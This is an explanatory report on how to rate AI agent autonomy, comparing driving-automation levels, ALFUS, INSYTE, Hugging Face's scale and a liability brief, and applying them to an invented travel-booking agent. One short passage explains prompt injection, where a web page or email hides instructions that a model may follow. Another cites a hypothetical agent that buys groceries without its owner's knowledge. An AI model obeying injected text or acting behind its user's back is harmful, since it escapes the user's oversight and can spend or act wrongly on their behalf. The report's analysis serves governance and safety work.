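# Generality, control and environment access as factors for rating AI agent autonomy

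## What is being rated, and the three factors

An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to take a series of actions in an environment to reach a goal. Agents write and test code, carry out research, deal with customers and buy things online. They differ widely in how much they do without a person, and researchers, companies and regulators have proposed several scales for rating this difference, which they usually call autonomy. The scales use some mix of three factors. Generality is the range of tasks and goals an agent can handle. Control is whether the user or the system decides when the agent acts and how it does the task. Environment access is what the agent can reach and change. The main difference between the scales is whether they treat all three factors as part of an autonomy rating.

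### From model to agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text (often images too) and produces text. The model cannot open a web page or send a payment on its own, so it relies on orchestration code, the software around it. This code passes the model the user's goal and a list of tools, which are functions the agent can call to read from or change its environment, such as a browser or a payment service. The model's output names a tool and the inputs for it. The orchestration code runs the call, adds the result to the model's next input and repeats this process until the model's output indicates that it has finished, the run hits a limit or the user has to answer a question. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop of planning, acting and observing to distinguish agents from other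 systems.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an expenses claim, which shows what the loop adds. A user asks the agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, categorizes the expense and submits it through the company's system. Then the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. A fixed script would probably stop there. The agent can instead ask the user whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, work out the cap from it, and try again. Without the connection to the expense software, the same model could still read the receipts but could not file them.

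Sources use different names for the software around the model. Reid and colleagues distinguish a "harness", which runs the loop and can hold approval checkpoints, from a "scaffold", which adds tools and memory. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), "scaffolding" covers both the tools and the code that connects them to the model. The same report makes a more useful distinction between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. An autonomy rating applies to the system in the setting where it runs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that the same model can yield very different agents, depending on the tools and environment that developers give it.

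Nobody has settled what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's describes language models that direct their own processes and tool use. A script that booked the same flight every Monday might meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's. Some definitions also require a minimum level of autonomy. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of agents along six axes, reserves the term "autonomous AI agent" for systems that can act without a person approving every step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead count a system that must consult its user before each action as an agent with low autonomy. The choice of definition determines whether the lowest levels of an autonomy scale contain any agents.

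### Why anyone rates autonomy

One reason to grade autonomy is oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without grades, a regulator would apply the same standard to an agent that executes a set workflow and to one that acts independently. That standard would be too strict for the first agent or too lax for the second.

Autonomy ratings also bear on liability. Negligence law asks whether someone took reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, which depends heavily on what they could control. A user who approved a mistaken purchase had a chance to stop it, while a user whose agent bought the item alone had little to decide beyond whether to use the agent and how to instruct it. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, uses this reasoning to define five liability levels and considers all three factors at each level.

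*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 widely used agents, which it documents from public information and correspondence with developers. To qualify, an agent had to meet minimum standards of autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. The requirements included making at least three tool calls without help and being able to make changes on a computer.

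These purposes require different facts. A court needs to know who could have prevented a particular harm, a safety team needs to know how much damage the agent could do, and a buyer needs to know how much supervision the product will require. Much of the disagreement between schemes is easier to understand once one knows what each scheme is for.

### Generality

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that plays only the board game Go, is at the low end of generality. Products such as Manus AI, an agent that can search the web, develop software and make purchases, are near the high end.

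Interface describes generality as a contrast between narrow, predefined tasks and broad, open-ended goals. This combines two things: how many kinds of task the agent can handle, and how loosely the user may state the goal. An investment agent might accept a goal as loose as "make money" but be useless for anything else. An office assistant might handle fifty kinds of task but need detailed instructions for each. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score the two separately, as generality and goal complexity.

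A product's advertising is a poor guide to its generality. Staufer and colleagues wanted only general-purpose agents in their index. They included Claude Code, which Anthropic advertises as a coding agent, because it can do general tasks by writing code. They excluded GitHub Copilot because they considered it a tool for coding only.

### Control

Control covers who decides when the agent acts (initiation) and how it does the task (method). An assistant that acts only when its user types a request leaves initiation to the user, whereas an agent that watches an inbox and alerts staff to urgent messages starts its own work. On method, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, contrasts an agent that follows a detailed operating procedure with one instructed to use its own judgement. The more of either decision the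 agent makes, the more autonomous it is on this factor.

A system can start a task on its own without choosing how to do it, and vice versa. For example, a nightly check on a company's servers may start automatically but follow the same steps every time, while a research assistant may start only when someone asks a question but then choose every source and step without help.

Approval requirements also belong under control, although they fit neither half neatly, because the system chooses the action but the user can still stop it. They can also differ from one action to the next. In Anthropic's apps, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so the same agent might read a calendar freely but have to ask before it sends an invitation. For long tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic offers a mode in which the user approves the whole plan at the start, because people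 who face dozens of separate prompts sometimes stop paying attention to them. An approval rule establishes that a user can stop an action, but it is hard to tell from a product's settings how carefully the user reviews the action before approving it.

### Environment access

Environment access ranges from a closed environment, through a few permitted domains, to the open web. A closed environment is a simulation or an isolated computer meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. An agent that analyses a spreadsheet on such a computer has low access, while one with a browser and a whole desktop has high access and can do roughly what a person using that desktop could do.

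Reach is only part of the factor. It also matters what the agent can read, what it can change, and whether anyone can undo the change. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards agency published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, has a grid that crosses an agent's permissions with the trustworthiness of its surroundings:

| | Read only | Limited changes | Full power to change |
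|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Looking up passages in a document store before answering | Working through one application's interface | Coding in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted environment | Research on the open web | Operating a browser | Operating a computer |

The lower row matters even for an agent that only reads. In an attack known as prompt injection, a web page or email contains hidden instructions aimed at the model, which may follow them. The harm depends largely on what other tools the agent has.

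Reversibility does not appear in the grid, though the workshop participants raised it as a separate consideration. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, whose mistakes are easy to correct, with one that sends emails to people outside the organisation. Purchases can be even harder to reverse, because a sale creates obligations. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible in a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. One of Anthropic's own models made the classifications. A bigger limitation is that the figure counts individual calls, not whole tasks. An agent that ran 99 searches and then bought one non-refundable ticket would score 1%, even though the purchase was the purpose of the task.

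Environment access depends on third parties as well as on developers and users. In *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*, Campbell (2026) reports that United Airlines believes these agents pose security risks and may violate federal transport and aviation rules. Such restrictions can suddenly remove part of an agent's environment without any change to its code.

### What a system can do and what it may do alone

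Capability is what a system can do, while autonomy, on most accounts, depends more on what its developers and users let it do alone. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before every action, while a much weaker one can run unattended on a simple job.

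Anthropic's measurements suggest that the gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice can be wide. Anthropic calls this a "deployment overhang". The evaluation group METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But in Claude Code, the median stretch of work between a start and a stop lasted around 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand ran longer than 42 minutes.

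The two figures are less comparable than they look, as Anthropic itself says. METR's figure measures a task's difficulty in human working time, under test conditions with nobody to consult and nothing real at stake. The Claude Code figure measures how long the model runs, with users interrupting and the model stopping to ask questions. The steady growth of the longest runs is better evidence for an overhang. If capability alone had driven this growth, Anthropic would have expected a jump with each new model, but it saw a smooth rise. Whether or not there is an overhang, a test that leaves people out cannot measure how much freedom they give an agent at work.

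### Levels and profiles

A scheme can report its result as a level or a profile. A level is a single rank for an agent's overall autonomy, such as "level 3 of 5". A profile is a set of scores, one for each factor, that aren't combined into a single rank. Interface uses levels, as do Feng and colleagues, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use profiles.

Levels are easier than profiles to write into a rule or a contract, but they work less well when an agent rates high on one factor and low on another. Feng and colleagues describe one agent that can only call a calculator but runs continuously in the background without supervision, and another that has many tools and keeps asking its user for feedback. A single scale has to rank one above the other. Feng and colleagues rate the calculator agent as more autonomous because they leave the number of tools out of the rating. A scale that gave enough weight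 to environment access would reverse the order. A profile avoids this problem by recording tool access and supervision separately, but someone making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the agent needs a licence, still has to work out how to weigh them.

### The travel agent

To compare the schemes, suppose a user tells an AI agent to arrange a trip to a conference for under $1,500. The agent browses live travel sites and decides for itself which sites to visit, in what order, and which flight and hotel to choose. The spending limit is part of the user's request, while the approval requirement is enforced by the orchestration code, which blocks the payment tool until the user approves the payment.

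This is realistic. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. A live trial that Travelport, Mastercard and two other companies announced on 12 November 2026 is an even closer match. According to *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (FinWave Japan, 2026), an AI travel agent fetched real offers from a major airline, the user approved the specific booking and price, and the agent paid without seeing the card number. The payment would not have gone through if the transaction had not matched what the user approved. The companies were demonstrating the technology and have not said when they will sell it.

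The invented agent has three variants, all with the same model inside:

- Variant A runs on copies of the travel sites with fake money. It still needs approval before it pays.
- Variant B works on the live sites, like the original, but pays without approval.
- Variant C can only search for flights. It has no tool for booking or paying, so there is no payment for the user to approve.

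## Earlier ratings for cars, unmanned vehicles and AI systems in general

Engineers graded the independence of machines long before language models could use tools. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to factory automation in the 1950s and undersea robots in the late 1970s. Most of the scales it surveys rank a system by how little it needs its operator, so they mainly measure control. Some also include the difficulty of the task or the surroundings.

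### The SAE levels for cars

The best-known scale is J3016, which covers driving and is published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its level names and numbers date from January 2014, according to *J3016* (2016). The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

The levels use three concepts. The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic, such as steering, braking and watching for hazards. The operational design domain is the set of conditions the system is designed for. The fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of that domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or the car puts itself into a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping at the roadside.

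| Level | Name | Who drives | Who handles the fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Human | Human | – |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human, while the system steers or controls speed | Human | Limited |
| 2 | Partial automation | Human supervises, while the system steers and controls speed | Human | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | Human, when the system asks | Limited |
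| 4 | High automation | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full automation | System | System | Unlimited |

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives traffic jam assist as an example of Level 2. The car keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead in a freeway jam, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its domain, and the user only has to be ready to take over. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate functions because a system that drives well in normal conditions may be unable to recover when something breaks.

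The operational design domain can be wide or narrow. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives freeway traffic jams and one neighbourhood in good weather as examples. It also notes that a level describes a feature, so one car can have features at several levels.

The size of the domain affects the level only at the last step, from Level 4 to Level 5. A car that drives itself around one neighbourhood is at Level 4, and so is a car that drives itself everywhere except in snow. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, puts Waymo's robotaxis at Level 4. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported that by June 2026 Waymo had taken them off freeways because some had entered construction zones. That shrinks their domain considerably but leaves them at Level 4. In the older wording that Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces,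 Level 5 requires a car to cope with all the road and weather conditions that a human driver can manage.

### What carries over from driving

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses the SAE levels as a precedent for rating AI agents. It interprets the levels as depending on how bounded the environment is, who is responsible for the driving task and how much human oversight the fallback provides. The first factor can be applied to AI agents quite easily. For example, a developer could define the operational design domain of a travel-booking agent as three named booking sites and purchases under $1,500, and have the orchestration code stop the agent from acting outside it.

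The SAE levels do not include generality, which matters little for cars because driving is one task in a bounded kind of environment. A car that can handle more roads is still only driving. SAE narrows the task further by excluding the passenger's strategic decisions, which it describes as "determining whether, when and where to travel".

The user of an AI agent often delegates that kind of decision. The travel agent knows where the conference is but chooses the departure time, the airline and the hotel. The open web also limits the task much less than a road does. A person with a browser can book a flight, file a tax return or run a shop, so a Level 5 for agents would have to specify which of these tasks the agent can do as well as where it can go.

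The fallback also fits poorly. A car can usually stop, and an agent that hasn't paid for anything can stop without harm. But an agent that stops after buying a non-refundable flight and before finding a hotel may leave the user worse off than if it had never started. The scale also has no obvious place for the travel agent's approval requirement. A Level 3 user takes over when the system asks, typically because something has gone wrong or the car is leaving its domain, and a Level 2 driver supervises all the time. The travel agent's user instead makes one decision per booking, even when everything is working.

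### ALFUS: mission, environment and human independence

In 2003 the US standards agency NIST began sponsoring a working group on unmanned systems, meaning robots that drive, fly, sail or dive with no operator aboard. More than 20 government organisations presented at the first workshop, and the group later worked closely with the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) sets out the group's results after 17 workshops.

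ALFUS has three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. To explain why all three are needed, the group gives the example of a washing machine, which runs a whole cycle without human help but nobody would call highly autonomous. The group originally called its central concept "levels of autonomy" and later renamed it "contextual autonomous capability". In the 2007 text, "autonomy level" refers only to the human independence axis, and the other two axes supply the context.

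Huang and colleagues propose several measures of human independence, including the share of mission time that operators spend interacting with the robot, the share of the plan that people write in advance, and how general the operator's instructions are. Those instructions range from controlling the motors directly, through setting a route and setting goals, to assigning a whole mission. A person assigns the mission even at the top of that range, so this measure has no level for a system that finds its own work. The group also wanted to measure the operator's mental workload but had no agreed unit for it. It considered counting screens or mouse clicks, or timing how long the operator could look away.

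To rate mission complexity, the assessor breaks a mission into subtasks, then breaks those down until only basic skills remain. The measures include how many layers this produces, how many vehicles must cooperate, how much of the mission the robot can perform without a prepared plan, and how much it understands about its situation.

**Environmental complexity.** This was the hardest axis to measure. The main proposal was a "solution ratio":

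environmental complexity = choices open to the robot ÷ choices that meet its objectives

In a flat, empty field every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If only two of ten routes work, it is 5. If none works, it is infinite, and for a robot that cannot move at all it is 0/0, which is undefined. The ratio does not distinguish a railway from a tunnel through rubble, because both leave one way forward and so score 1. The group therefore added a rating for how tight the fit is, in which a bridge only 5% wider than the robot counts as "highly restrictive". It also tried listing features of the environment, including soil, weather, obstacles and radio interference. But these features interact. Clay may be easy to cross until a hard rain makes it nearly impassable for a light vehicle, and the group had no formula for such interactions.

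For communication with non-specialists, Huang and colleagues also give short reference descriptions at five points on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simplest yes-or-no tasks | Static, simple | Remote control |
| 1 | Single skills | Static, simple, low risk | Human decides; interacts 66–95% of the time |
| 4 | Tasks for one vehicle, limited real-time planning | Dynamic but simple, medium risk | Human approves decisions; interacts 36–65% of the time |
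| 7 | Team tasks, high real-time planning | Highly dynamic, adversarial, high risk | Human sets strategic goals; interacts 6–35% of the time |
| 10 | Teams of teams, fully real-time planning | Least room for error, highest risk | Almost no human interaction |

### Why the ALFUS axes were hard to combine

Each axis score is a weighted average of the individual measures. The group considered averaging the three axis scores into one number, but generally agreed that this would oversimplify. In its example, a robot that scores 5 on every axis has the same total, 15, as one that scores 2 for mission, 5 for environment and 8 for independence, although the second does much simpler work with much less help.

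Averages also cause problems within an axis. A robot with poor perception cannot carry out complex tactics however good its planning is, so Huang and colleagues suggest sometimes using the lower of the two scores instead of the average. Weights cause problems too. In a sample calculation, a subtask scores 6 and 8 on two measures with weights of 1 and 1.2, which gives (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8. This method divides by the number of measures, so two perfect 10s would come to 11, which is off the scale. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 2.2, would give the subtask 7.1. The group left open whether weights should add up to a fixed total and used only weights of 0 and 1 for the time being.

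The axes also overlap. For a search robot, a rubble pile is part of the environment and also most of the mission. How difficult the ground is also depends on the machine, since a large vehicle can cross a wide ditch but not a narrow bridge. Huang and colleagues ask whether an ant and a robot that both act without human help should have the same level of autonomy. They tentatively answer that the number might be the same while the contexts are "totally different", and they doubt that scores from different programmes will always be comparable.

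ALFUS also has a gap in generality. Mission complexity measures how difficult a mission is, so a robot that does one very difficult thing can score highly. The number of different missions a robot can handle, and how easily it switches between them, appear only as ideas for a possible fourth axis. The 2007 text did not settle these questions. The working group later formed a performance measures subcommittee within SAE, according to Huang's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I*.

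### INSYTE: eight axes for any AI system

Porter and colleagues designed INSYTE partly to address the weaknesses of single scales. Carmakers use terms like "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because it is unclear where Level 3 begins. Level 3 requires a human fallback for cars but not on one maritime scale. In 2018, during debates on a forerunner of the Automated Vehicles Act, a UK minister told Parliament that the SAE levels were too imprecise for technical standards.

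INSYTE scores a system from 0 to 5 on each of eight axes. The scores are plotted on a radar chart, where each axis is a spoke and the scores join up into a shape, without being added into a total. There are 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible shapes. For each axis, the user chooses the level whose description best fits the system as its designers intend to deploy it, and writes down a reason. If two neighbouring levels both seem to fit, Porter and colleagues suggest the higher one, to avoid underestimating the risk.

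One of the systems they chart is CLARA, an assistant that phones patients, for example to check for complications after surgery. CLARA 1 follows a script and uses a classifier to interpret the patient's answers. CLARA 4 uses several agents built on large language models and can also order tests, book scans, make appointments and prescribe medicine. The table gives the two ends of each axis and both versions' scores.

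| Axis | Level 0 | Level 5 | CLARA 1 | CLARA 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Rules cover everything | Mostly high-level objectives | 1 | 4 |
| Adaptiveness | Works only without uncertainty or change | Adapts to a wide range of changes, some unforeseen | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth of function | One type of task | Variants of many types of task | 1 | 4 |
| Depth of function | One routine step | Many very complex steps | 2 | 5 |
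| Environmental diversity | Nothing else in the environment | Unlimited kinds of element and interaction | 1 | 4 |
| Environmental dynamism | Little or no change | At least two of frequency, speed and size of change are high | 1 | 3 |
| Independence from intervention | Needs constant human action | Needs none in any intended context | 4 | 5 |
| Independence from oversight | Needs constant monitoring | People check only after an accident or incident | 2 | 1 |

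CLARA 4 scores higher than CLARA 1 on every axis except the last, where it scores lower because clinicians have to review the actions it takes after a call. It would be hard to show on a single scale that a system had become both far more capable and more closely supervised.

The breadth and depth axes also separate two properties that ALFUS mostly combines. Breadth is close to generality, while depth, which covers how many steps a task takes and how complex they are, is close to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal complexity.

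Some of the scores are debatable. CLARA 4 gets a 5 for independence from intervention, the level for systems that need no human intervention, even though a clinician decides which patients it calls and approves some of what it does afterwards. The underspecification scores for CLARA 2 and CLARA 3, the versions in between, are even more questionable. CLARA 2 is one prompted language model with minimal rules and scores 2, while CLARA 3 adds a framework of hand-written logic and scores 3. More rules should mean a lower score, so these two scores appear to be reversed.

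Breadth depends heavily on how finely the assessor divides tasks. Porter and colleagues also chart three components of a self-driving car. They give emergency braking a breadth of 1 and the component that handles junctions a breadth of 5, because they count stopping, yielding, merging and turning as different types of task. SAE treats all of these as parts of one driving task. Both approaches are valid, but a breadth score means little without the list of tasks it counts.

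Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the INSYTE framework in two rounds, mostly on healthcare and transport systems. In the first round, four of seven people said the process took "some effort" or less. The authors then clarified the descriptions, and all nine people in the second round said the same. Fifteen of the sixteen thought INSYTE could be useful in their work, though some had trouble choosing between levels 2 and 3, particularly for breadth and depth. The published results cover ease of use and usefulness but not whether two people scoring the same system would agree, and the CLARA scores suggest that they often might not.

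### The travel agent on both sets of axes

The scores below are the author's own, based on the published level descriptions and on the assumptions that variant A's copied sites do not change while it runs and that variant B's user checks each booking afterwards.

| Axis | Original | A: copied sites | B: no approval | C: search only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALFUS (0–10)** | | | | |
| Mission complexity | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
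| Environmental complexity | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Human independence | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| **INSYTE (0–5)** | | | | |
| Underspecification | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Adaptiveness | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth of function | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Depth of function | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Environmental diversity | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Environmental dynamism | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Independence from intervention | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
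| Independence from oversight | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The original agent's rating of 6 for human independence is a compromise between two ALFUS levels. The agent matches the description of level 4 because the user approves the payment. But if the user spends two minutes on a half-hour run, the interaction takes about 7% of the time, which matches level 7.

The environmental score is unreliable for a different reason. Suppose the sites offer 10,000 combinations of flight and hotel, and 500 of them cost less than $1,500, which gives a solution ratio of 20. If the user raises the limit and 5,000 combinations qualify, the ratio falls to 2, although the websites are the same. Read literally, the formula rates the environment as simpler when the user has a larger budget. This is the overlap between mission and environment that the ALFUS group worried about.

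The approval requirement lowers the INSYTE scores on both of the last two axes. Following the CLARA 4 precedent would instead give the original agent a 5 for independence from intervention, the same as variant B, and only the oversight axis would show that one of them can spend money unchecked.

Averaging the ALFUS scores, which the group advised against, gives 5 for the original agent, which books the trip, and 5.3 for variant C, the search tool. Variant C scores higher because nobody has to approve anything it does, but one different judgement would reverse the order. In INSYTE, variant C has the lowest score in the row for independence from intervention, because level 1 includes systems that only inform a human decision. The two frameworks use different definitions of the task. Variant C does the whole task alone if the task is to search for flights, but it leaves most of the work to the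 user if the task is to arrange a trip.

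## Five levels for deciding who is liable

Interface's brief combines generality, which the SAE levels leave out, with control and environment access in a single level from 1 to 5. The levels are meant to help courts decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. Lisa Soder, Julia Smakman, Connor Dunlop and Oliver Sussman wrote the brief with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British AI policy institute. It grew out of papers for workshops at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference. One of these, *Levels of Autonomy* by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, offers only a "preliminary" taxonomy.

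### The Hugging Face scale

Interface revised its levels after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published a similar scale in January 2025. That scale rates programs by how much of their behaviour the model determines. It appears in Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025). *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), a paper by four of the company's researchers (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues), words it slightly differently. The examples in the last column, about a shop that receives complaints, are invented.

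| Name | What the model determines | Who controls what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow | The developer controls everything | Summarises a complaint |
| Router | Which prewritten path the program takes | Developer: the functions. System: when each one runs | Sends the complaint to refunds or repairs |
| Tool call | How a function runs | Developer: the functions and when they run. System: how they run | Looks up the order, choosing the search terms |
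| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with what | Developer: the functions available. System: which to use, when and how | Keeps working until the complaint is settled |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it also runs | The system | Writes its own program for handling complaints |

The levels are not cumulative. A router controls when functions run but not how. At the next level, the system controls how they run, but the developer again decides when. So even a scale that covers only control has to rank one kind of control above another, and Hugging Face ranks "how" above "when" without giving a reason.

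Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build agents at the top level, where an agent writes and runs new code and could create security breaches that the developer did not foresee. At the four lower levels, the developer controls which code the agent can use, and can block it from communicating with third parties, for example.

This criterion does not consider where the code runs. A coding agent on an isolated computer creates and executes new code, so it fits the table's description of full autonomy even if it cannot affect anything outside. Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues limit full autonomy to code "beyond predefined constraints". This may exclude the isolated agent, since isolation is a constraint. If it does, the environment affects the level without appearing in the scale.

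Both Hugging Face texts list several other properties separately from the levels, including versatility (which is close to generality), action surfaces (the places where an agent can do things) and proactivity (the amount of goal-directed behaviour without a direct request). Hugging Face's example of proactivity is a system that monitors a refrigerator and, without the owner's knowledge, buys whatever is running out. Such a system can be highly proactive and still do only one thing.

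### What Interface added

Interface added environment access and a description of the user's role at each level. The description of the user's role matters for liability because the human in Hugging Face's blog post is the developer, while Interface compares the system with the user.

A tax calculator with fixed formulas is at the bottom of the Hugging Face scale because its developer controls everything it does. Its user controls almost nothing except the numbers that go in. If a formula is wrong, the developer is the obvious person to blame. A rule that made users liable for all low-autonomy software would wrongly hold the user liable here.

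Interface partly avoids this problem because its levels are meant to supplement other law. Its appendix covers product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for a defect that was present when the product left its control, such as one that makes a portable charger catch fire. The developer of a faulty tax calculator could be liable on the same basis. The levels are more useful when nothing is clearly defective and the dispute is about who should have been more careful.

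### From control to liability

Tort law lets an injured person claim compensation even from someone they have no contract with. According to Interface, the injured person typically has to identify a harm, connect it to a particular person or company, and show that reasonable care would have prevented it.

AI agents make each step harder. Suppose an agent wrongly reports an online seller for fraud. The seller may lose only potential earnings, which are harder to claim for than property damage. One company may have trained the model, another may have written the orchestration code and a third may have designed the interface, so the seller may not know whose mistake caused the harm. And if the agent misread an ambiguous request, it is unclear whether the user should have written a clearer one or the developer should have made the agent better at handling ambiguity.

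Interface would decide liability by asking who was best placed to prevent the harm. As the user's control shrinks, a court should expect more care from the developer. Interface uses "developer" for everyone who built part of the agent, and it suggests that a court will often need to hold them jointly responsible. The seller then doesn't have to work out which part failed.

That reasoning concerns negligence. Under strict liability, a person can be liable even after taking every reasonable precaution. It usually applies only to abnormally dangerous activities. Interface gives the example of a chemical plant that meets every safety standard but has a leak that injures people in nearby villages. Interface suggests that level 5 agents might be dangerous enough to qualify, because they have very open access and leave people few chances to intervene.

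The table combines what Interface's text says about the levels:

| Level | Tasks and oversight | Negligence, in the summary | Negligence, in the main text | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A few narrow tasks, substantial user oversight | Mostly the user | Mostly the user | Unlikely |
| 3 | Limited range of actions, possibly with user approval for payments | Starts to move to developers | Mostly the user | Unlikely |
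| 4 | Broad goals, possibly with permitted domains or approval of plans and payments | Starts to move to developers | Moves away from the user | Depends on the checks |
| 5 | Broad goals, very open access, minimal human intervention | More with developers | Moves away from the user | Possible |

The summary and the main text are inconsistent about level 3. In the summary, responsibility starts to move to developers at this level, but the main text groups it with the levels at which the user is "in charge". The inconsistency affects many current products, in which the user approves some actions and leaves the rest to the agent.

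The argument for strict liability also has a gap, because strict liability depends on how dangerous an activity is, and an autonomous agent is not necessarily dangerous. An agent that independently plans dinners, finds recipes and orders groceries could score high on all three factors, but its mistakes would mostly do little harm. A program that only adjusts one valve in a chemical plant has very little generality, but it could kill people. Environment access comes closest to measuring the danger, but only if it covers the damage an agent could do as well as what it can reach.

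### What the Automated Vehicles Act says

Interface takes the idea that liability should follow control from British law on self-driving cars. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not doing so, while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. This person is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives, for instance if it runs a red light.

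The immunity ends if the car tells the user to take over and the time allowed for this runs out. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or a badly parked car that the user has chosen to leave. Users also lose it if they tamper with the equipment to make the feature work outside its authorised locations and circumstances.

Interface bases its rule for levels 1 to 3 on the claim that under the Act, "users are liable when they are 'in charge' of the vehicle". But the user-in-charge is the person who has the immunity, as Interface correctly explains elsewhere in the brief. The rule still makes sense if "in charge" means "in control", because anyone who is driving remains liable. The difference matters for agents because the user of a typical agent can step in but is not doing the work, which is roughly the position of a user-in-charge. A close analogy with the Act would protect this user at a level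 where Interface's main text would leave most of the liability with them.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has a single self-driving test, although Interface also describes it as using levels of autonomy. A vehicle passes if it can drive itself safely and legally with nobody monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The result can differ by location and circumstances, so the same car might pass on a motorway and fail in a city centre. For each self-driving feature, the authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes, and whether the feature needs a user-in-charge. Because the authorisation records control and environment separately, it is more like a profile than a level.

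The Act also makes someone else responsible when the user is not. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle able to pass the test. If nobody is in charge during a journey, a licensed operator has to detect and respond to problems. Interface explains that under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the injured person first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. This may help victims more than any set of levels would, because they get paid before anyone settles who was in control.

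The rules on taking over could be particularly useful for agents. Before liability can return to the user, the car must give a warning that the user can perceive, allow enough time to respond, keep driving safely in the meantime and cope if the user does nothing. Similar conditions could apply when an agent asks for approval. The request would have to show what the agent is about to do and leave time to check it, and the agent would have to do something safe if no answer came. Interface similarly says that handing control back should restore the user's responsibility only if the user can intervene.

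### What has happened to the Act since

The Act became law in May 2024, but the parts that Interface relies on have not taken effect. None of Part 1, which covers authorisation, was in force on 11 June 2026. A user-in-charge must be in an authorised vehicle, so nobody could yet qualify for the immunity. Ministers also cannot authorise a vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The consultation on a draft statement was due to run until 9 September 2026, according to *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), an article by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, under its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

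Some other parts are further along. Simmons & Simmons report that a permit scheme for driverless taxi and bus services came into force on 15 May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use terms such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market a vehicle to British users unless it is officially authorised or listed as able to drive itself. The rule is meant to stop drivers from thinking the car is responsible for the driving when they are.

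London's first robotaxi service, from Uber and the British company Wayve, started in early September 2026 without using the new permits. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, which must have a human driver. A photograph in *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets as Europe weighs more self-driving vehicles* (Associated Press, 2026) shows the driver with his hands ready to intervene. Under the Act, a car that someone is watching like this is not travelling "autonomously". In October, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) noted that no fully autonomous passenger service had launched anywhere in Europe.

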